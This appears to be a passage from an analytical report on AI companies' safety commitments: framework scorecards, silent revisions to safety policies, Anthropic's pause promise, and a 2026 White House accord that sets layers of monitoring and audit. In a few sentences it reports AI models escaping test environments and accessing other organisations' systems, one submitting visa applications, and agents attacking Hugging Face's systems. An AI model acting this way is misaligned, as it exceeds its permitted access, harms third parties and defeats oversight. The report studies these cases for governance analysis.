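| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| **Median company** | 50% | 18% | D- |
| **Lowest** | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

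The three rankings agree fairly well. Anthropic came first or a close second in each. Both Wang et al. and the institute placed Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta behind Google. All three groups complain that companies make promises too vague for outsiders to check.

The levels are much further apart, partly because the scorers asked different questions. Wang and colleagues gave a point for showing that a company had taken a step at all, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether a reader could predict what the company would do in a crisis. A company can easily pass the first test and fail the second. The level also depends on who does the scoring. The institute's experts graded Anthropic's safety framework B-, using SaferAI's indicators and drawing on evidence SaferAI had supplied, but SaferAI had given an earlier version 34%. The order of the companies is therefore safer to rely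 on than a headline such as "AI companies keep half their promises", which depends on one team's scale.

Even the scorers' agreement on the order is weaker evidence than three separate studies would normally provide. They read many of the same company documents, and two of them shared some evidence because SaferAI helped the institute. A company that describes its safety work unusually well will tend to score well with all three.

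None of the scorers could go back and take their own measurements, as the technicians in Gujarat did. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' public statements and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Under that assumption, it would have accepted Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, although METR, which had seen the private figures, judged that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

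## Tracking how AI companies' commitments change

A score for a safety framework applies only to the version the scorers read. Anthropic, for example, has rewritten its framework since SaferAI scored it in 2025. Checking whether a company's promises last requires comparing each version with the one before it. Most readers will instead rely on the company's own summary of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those summaries leave out.

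### Tracing 710 commitments

Twelve developers had published frameworks, and Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of them. Seven of the developers had revised theirs. Anthropic had published nine versions, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI two each. Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including those that appeared only in the later version of a pair.

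Under Zhu's scheme, a change is material if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it must publish, or what happens after a bad result. Replacing "will" with "aim to", or "aim to" with "may", is therefore material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Dropping an item that follows "for example" is not material, but dropping one from a list that begins with "including" is, because the company had promised to cover everything on the list.

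Zhu then compared each material change with whatever the company had published about the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change is announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the reader would learn only that something in that area had changed, and silent if the reader would learn nothing about it. This gives two versions of the silent revision rate:

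strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes five material changes. It announces that it will test models every six months instead of every three. It loosens two security rules but says only that it has "updated our security requirements". It also stops using an outside laboratory and stops publishing its test results, without mentioning either change. One change is announced, two are partially announced and two are silent. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is 4/5, or 80%, and the lenient rate, which does not, is 2/5, or 40%.

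### How much the companies left out

Companies published accounts of eight of the revisions. Those accounts omitted 64% of the material changes by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one.

| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0** | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| **Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0** | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
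| **OpenAI, beta to 2** | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| **Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0** | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| **Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1** | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| **Meta, 1.1 to 2** | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| **Microsoft, 1 to 2026** | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| **Naver, 2024 to 2.0** | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs all belong to xAI. The company published no account of any of them, so Zhu left its 88 material changes out of the rates. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

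Zhu also left out the revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the policy with every change marked. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu checked one redline, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it showed all five material changes. Someone who read only Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed one of those changes and learned only the general subject of another. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest rewrite.

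Longer explanations don't seem to make revisions much clearer. Anthropic wrote about 14,000 words on version 3.0 but left two-thirds of the material changes unclear or unmentioned. Google DeepMind did best, with 358 words on version 3.1. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

The figures also depend on the unit counted. The strict rate falls to 49% if a reader only needs to know that a section changed and in which direction.

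Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its version 1.1 file with a different text under the same label. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the replacement dropped models that would only match them. Copies of version 1.1 downloaded that spring could therefore differ in which models they covered.

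### Which way the commitments moved

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but replaced that promise with a clause that leaves outside testing to its discretion. xAI had said it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. In June 2026 it replaced that limit with a general statement that risks must be acceptable.

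The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which Meta added in a single revision. Including them lowers the share of changes that weakened a commitment to 48%, so the companies were loosening old promises while making new ones at a similar rate. A count of changes can't show whether the new promises made up for the weakened ones, because it gives dropping a promise to pause the same weight as holding a meeting less often. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakening it, although excluding those only lowers the 75% to 70%.

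Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about weakenings. For example, Google DeepMind had defined a danger threshold partly by AI progress reaching about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It deleted the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

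Microsoft used to promise to review its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, describing the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the longest interval the EU's Code of Practice allows, so Microsoft seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise with the legal minimum.

The difference between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but several of those had only two or four strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in the new measures they worked on than in the old ones they dropped.

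### How far to trust the figures

The coding is the study's main weakness. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and had a hypothesis to test, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the later checks. Anthropic makes Claude, and its policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes in the table. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Anthropic's two revisions contain 103 of the 230 weakenings. But Claude models could all miss the same things, and checks by more Claude models would not reveal this.

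The coders also had trouble agreeing on how openly a company had announced a change. When Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to quote. It is unclear whether 64% is high, because nobody has measured the same rate for banks' or newspapers' codes.

Like SaferAI's scores, the figures describe what companies promise rather than what they do. Researchers can compare the two by following one promise over several years.

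### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the scaling of its models, delay their deployment, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". This commitment didn't depend on what any rival did.

In October 2024 Anthropic softened its rule for models that needed stronger safeguards than it had ready. The company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two of its executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Yet Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. A narrower promise remained in the May 2025 version, which still required Anthropic to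 pause training if a model became too capable for the security it had in place.

The 2024 revision also loosened requirements that Anthropic had recently failed to meet. Anthropic (2026) reports in its version history that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The new version extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself and gave reasons for both changes, including that the deadline led to rushed tests. Still, a company that can extend a deadline after missing it will rarely remain in breach of its own policy for long.

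On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include making a strong case that a model is safe, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Zhu classes the removal of the pause promise as an announced change.

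### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was describing the situation in which game theory predicts a pledge will break.

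When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It said governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. The strongest security it might need, against the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" according to a report by the research organisation RAND. The company wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could keep.

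Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It says it rejected this option because a loose definition would have undermined the policy's intent. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, since outsiders would have found a loose definition harder to notice than an openly weakened commitment.

Anthropic acknowledged in the new version that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before the promise was tested. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

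Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answered part of this criticism in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, a commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company was doing exactly that.

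Anthropic employees may have sincerely described the policy as binding, even though its text allowed the company to change it. An outsider can't enforce what an employee says in conversation, so the text was the better guide to what Anthropic would do. The promise lasted less than two and a half years, and for most of that time it was narrower than the original.

### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic has since partly reversed this change. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, goes slightly further by adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the policy doesn't otherwise cover. It would be hard to show that the company had broken this commitment, because it promises only to consider pausing.

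In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the same essay he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development as a whole was "both infeasible and undesirable". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights than it had at the time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

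This delay is close to what the 2023 promise required, although Anthropic had withdrawn that promise nine months earlier. The company showed more restraint than its policy alone would have suggested. But outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The commentator still thinks something was postponed, because Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

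It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Outsiders can infer something about Anthropic's current priorities from a voluntary delay, but they have little basis for predicting what the company will do when a rival is about to overtake it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

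Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones for "highly capable" models. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does. If a rival has only a single better safety measure, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

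These conditions leave out the case critics worry about most. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, but one competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and not all its competitors are safe, so it has not promised to delay in this case. The same is true if that competitor is careful but publishes too little for Anthropic to tell.

The meaning of "highly capable" has changed too. In February 2026 Anthropic applied it to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is crossed if AI progress doubles compared with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It is also crossed if the models can replace all of the company's research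 scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual rate and AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It argues that such a trend might merely continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. It admits that it has found this hard to define.

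In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Zhu counts the clause as an announced weakening because OpenAI listed it in the framework's changelog. In September 2025, Google DeepMind also began to allow itself to consider marginal risk in deployment decisions, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

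There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, one company may protect nobody by withholding it from its customers. A promise to hold back as long as others do can also sustain cooperation in a repeated game, and a company may be more likely to keep that promise than one that would require it to lose to its competitors.

Marginal risk can look small for every company at once. Suppose two unguarded models together let 100 people a year make a dangerous toxin, and nearly all of them could use either model. Withdrawing one might stop only five people. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds little, while together they are responsible for all 100. The least careful developer can also trigger the clauses, even if it has never signed anything. And a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to judge its rivals' safeguards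 harshly.

Anthropic has set rules for using this argument. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, its risk report must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This makes it harder for executives to use the excuse quietly, though everyone who must approve the report is part of Anthropic's own governance.

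### Google's pledge on weapons

Some commitments lie outside safety frameworks. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Later that year, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

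On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. Its new principles call for human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that would support national security, among other things.

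Google's old pledge was unusually easy to check, because an outsider who learned that Google had signed a contract to build a weapon would have known that the pledge was broken. Under the new principles, Google could sign the same contract and say that it had carried out due diligence. The change removed the clearest ground for objecting if Google built weapons, though it doesn't show that Google went on to do so.

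Google published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day it dropped its weapons pledge. A study that covers only safety frameworks, as Zhu's does, would include the new version but not the dropped pledge.

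## The White House accord of September 2026 and what has followed

Almost twenty months after Google dropped its list of forbidden uses, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed it. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". On the day he signed the accord, he ordered federal agencies to adopt his term, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

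### Four layers of control

The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and it commits each signatory to four layers of controls and audits.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
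2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

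Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet and logs in to another company's server. The first layer should detect and stop it. The internal team would find out how the model escaped and have engineers fix the gap, the auditor would test the fix, and the board committee would press the executives if it was late. This is a realistic example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

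The promise about hacking is the most definite one in the accord, because the owner of a server can report an attack whatever the developer's records show. It is also very hard to keep. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026) cites an Axios report from shortly before the signing that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these may be trivial, but the accord sets no threshold for which ones count.

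The other promises mostly concern procedure. The auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If a developer designed its monitoring software to catch only the crudest hacking attempts, and the software caught them, the auditor could truthfully report that the control worked. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar task, and their certificates made no measurable difference to emissions.

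None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, whereas the Seoul commitments at least included a promise to do so. Under the accord, a company that finds a problem has to fix it, but the text does not specify whether customers can keep using the model in the meantime.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they agreed on a minimum set of tests at these meetings, auditors would have a firmer standard to check against. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since customers have already sued over the companies' alleged plan to slow down together.

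The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and say they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them. On paper, this makes the accord more durable than the 2023 pledge, which its signatories meant to last only until regulation replaced it.

### Who wrote it and who signed

Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, which each had several sources. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped win over the other guests, and two of Politico's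 sources said that he and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

The accord fits Zuckerberg's view that companies have strong reasons of their own to make their systems safe. It contains nothing about the joint limits on pace that Amodei proposed 17 days before the lunch.

More than a dozen technology leaders attended the lunch. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two Palantir executives among those who did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon are the most important non-signatories, because both develop advanced models and signed the 2023 pledge. They can benefit from any public trust the accord creates without agreeing to hire an auditor.

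The companies that did not sign are not necessarily less careful than those that did. When METR compared safety frameworks in December 2025, Microsoft's included danger thresholds, conditions for halting development, and conditions for halting deployment. The frameworks of two signatories, Nvidia and xAI, each lacked at least one of these.

### What the text leaves out

The accord sets no consequences for a breach, and no one outside the companies has both a reason and the power to enforce it, as the unions in Bangladesh did. The Federal Trade Commission comes closest, because it could treat it as deception if a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had.

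The text doesn't name an auditor either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat normally did. The results may also be impossible to compare. One auditor might spend three months attacking a company's models while another spends a week reading a different company's internal policies, and both companies could claim to have kept their promise. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated "similar steps" to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which is a generous description because the accord does not require a company to give its auditor employee-level access.

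No clause in the accord requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that the signatories said the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But under the fourth layer, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public might learn that an audit took place without learning what it found.

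A self-regulation scheme can work even if it keeps its findings from the public. INPO, the nuclear operators' inspectorate, also keeps its grades from the public, but it shows them to rival chief executives and to an insurer that can raise a plant's premiums. The accord does not require that a bad report reach anyone outside the company who could act on it.

The text also has no procedure for leaving and no end date. A signatory could stop its audits in 2028 without telling the other five. British newspapers, by contrast, have to decide every few years whether to sign IPSO's contract again, so everyone can see who has left.

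### The task force and the December deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who also heads the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the vice chairs. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027. It adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

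*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had already taken its first "action" after, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. If Anthropic didn't intend this, it was the kind of behaviour that the accord's first layer should prevent. But the accord doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether a company has broken it.

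Representatives of the six companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed to the first deadlines. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns. The table gives the commitments from the White House's statement, as listed in Stan (2026), *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

| Step | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal team** | Set one up to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
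| **Outside auditor** | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| **Roadmap** | Announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| **Minimum standards** | Adopt its own standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| **Board committee** | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone will be able to count how many of the six roadmaps have appeared. The internal teams and the auditors will be harder to verify unless the companies identify them. Stan also points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire one on 30 December, receive its first report two years later and still have met every deadline in the table.

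The deadlines also fall in an awkward order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls. An auditor could spend that month helping its client write good standards, but it would later have to judge controls it had helped design. The standards are internal, so each company may set its own.

The statement is least firm about the board committee. According to CNA (2026), the White House wrote that the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January. In a study of safety frameworks, Zhu counted a change from "will" to "aim to" as a material weakening. The wording here lets the companies miss the deadline without breaking their commitment, though it doesn't weaken an earlier deadline, because this one is new.

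The December meeting is still evidence that the accord was more than publicity. Officials brought all six companies back within ten weeks and got deadlines from them. Ferguson attended, and his agency would find it easier to prove that a company had deceived the public about a promise with a deadline than about a vague one. As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had arrived. The Seoul commitments also had a deadline, and eight of the 20 signatories failed to do what they had promised and faced few consequences.

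### Self-policing and its critics

Trump wants AI companies to police themselves. At the United Nations the week before the signing, he and President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed regulating AI before it causes harm, while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for "a single set of global principles and standards". The administration's main concern is keeping the United States ahead in AI, which is the aim Trump gave the task force. A rule that slowed American developers could help their Chinese competitors. His administration hasn't always taken such a light approach. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring note that in June he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, and they describe the accord as a move in the other direction.

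Huang went further, telling reporters there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). If he is right, companies will build safe systems because doing so is profitable, and the country needs no law and has little need for an accord. But a company's signature would then be weak evidence of what it would do if safety cost it money.

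Zuckerberg made a more modest case, calling the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept and saying it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. Other industries have faced the same trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, and a weak text that six rivals sign may achieve more than a strict one that only two would. The December dates give him some support, since the companies took on more definite obligations within ten weeks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also calls the framework a positive step in many ways but still sees unanswered questions about how to govern frontier AI.

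Critics object mainly to how much the accord leaves to the companies. MercoPress quotes two law professors whom the BBC consulted. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney said the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation could produce "only minimal safeguards". Common Dreams reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

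The two sides disagree less about the safeguards themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shares many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent outside evaluation, but if it became law, companies could not drop these measures whenever they liked. Illinois already requires safety audits, and in October California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. That process could help determine who is fit to be an auditor, a question the accord leaves open.

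With so many legislators working on new laws, the companies may have hoped that a voluntary promise would make those laws seem less urgent. Modest programmes have had that effect in experiments, most of all when the whole industry joined. If that was their aim, they failed in California, and the accord is less reassuring without Microsoft and Amazon.

The accord might also give its signatories an advantage over smaller companies. Suppose that an internal team, an auditor and the related paperwork cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $50 billion, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up with sales of $20 million. The signatories will also develop the standards at their own meetings. If Congress later wrote those standards into law, newcomers would have to follow rules that their largest competitors had designed.

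For now this objection is fairly weak, because a start-up can ignore the accord. A later law could also impose fewer requirements on small companies, as California's SB 53 does by requiring safety frameworks only from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The main danger is how Congress might codify the accord, which is a reason to involve outsiders in writing the standards before that happens.

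### Withheld models and delayed training

The companies conceded very little by signing the accord, so what they gave up outside it is a better guide to how they will behave when safety requires large sacrifices.

The day before the White House lunch, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Cancelling a release means giving up sales and the chance to win customers from rivals, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems two months earlier, and a second accident could have been far more expensive than a delay. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the company would put safety first if the danger fell mostly on other people.

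OpenAI's gap between releases was also short, with GPT-6.2 Astra coming out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the company cancelled GPT-6.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked these two models first and second in November. Both companies therefore showed some restraint in the same autumn that they released the leading public models.

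Anthropic's delay may do little to postpone danger. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. The group's model suggests that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the improvements when the training run begins.

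The estimate leaves out the improvements in alignment and security that Anthropic wanted the time for. If six weeks of security work stopped a thief from copying the model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if it barely changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. The estimate also doesn't measure what the delay costs Anthropic, which matters more for judging whether the company will keep its promises.

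Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more capable). The wait attracted less attention than the training delay but could have a larger effect. Lifland predicts that a 14-day wait, kept in force throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

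The 14-day wait has more effect than a single training delay because it applies to every new model. If a developer builds a model every two months and uses each one to speed up work on the next, the wait sets it back with each model. Each setback is shorter than the full 14 days because the developer's researchers can still use the previous model.

Anthropic can end the experiment whenever it likes, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether an engineer had used a new model on the tenth day, though METR's staff inside the company might be able to. Rivals also have little commercial reason to copy the wait, since it would slow their research without making a difference customers could see in the product. If other companies adopted it anyway, that would be much better evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top" than if they matched a practice that had few drawbacks for them.

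### Amodei's case for legislation

Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. He calls Anthropic's actions "first steps" towards a framework he wants the law to require of every frontier developer. In September he wanted companies to start without waiting for a law, but by November he was outlining one. It would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

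The table compares the accord with the parts of Amodei's proposal that Lifland quotes.

| | The accord | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessing risk** | Each company monitors its models | Each company completes a risk assessment whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally |
| **Outside checks** | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and embedded evaluators |
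| **Disclosure** | None required | Companies publicly disclose serious incidents |
| **Stopping a model** | No outside power | The government can block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk is unacceptable |
| **Using new models to improve AI** | No limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |

Lifland supports the risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. He also accepts that the government should be able to block a model, despite "many huge problems", because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to judge the risks of their own work. The science of risk assessment is still immature, so he expects officials and companies to argue over many of these decisions. He would prefer to limit the computing power developers can use for AI research. He also wants governments to pause that research as soon as possible while they negotiate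 a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

A company in the lead may gain from a law that slows everyone down, so Amodei's support for one is not purely a sacrifice. But his proposal also shows how much competition limits what a company will do alone. It would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, whereas Anthropic's unilateral commitment is to wait 14 days.
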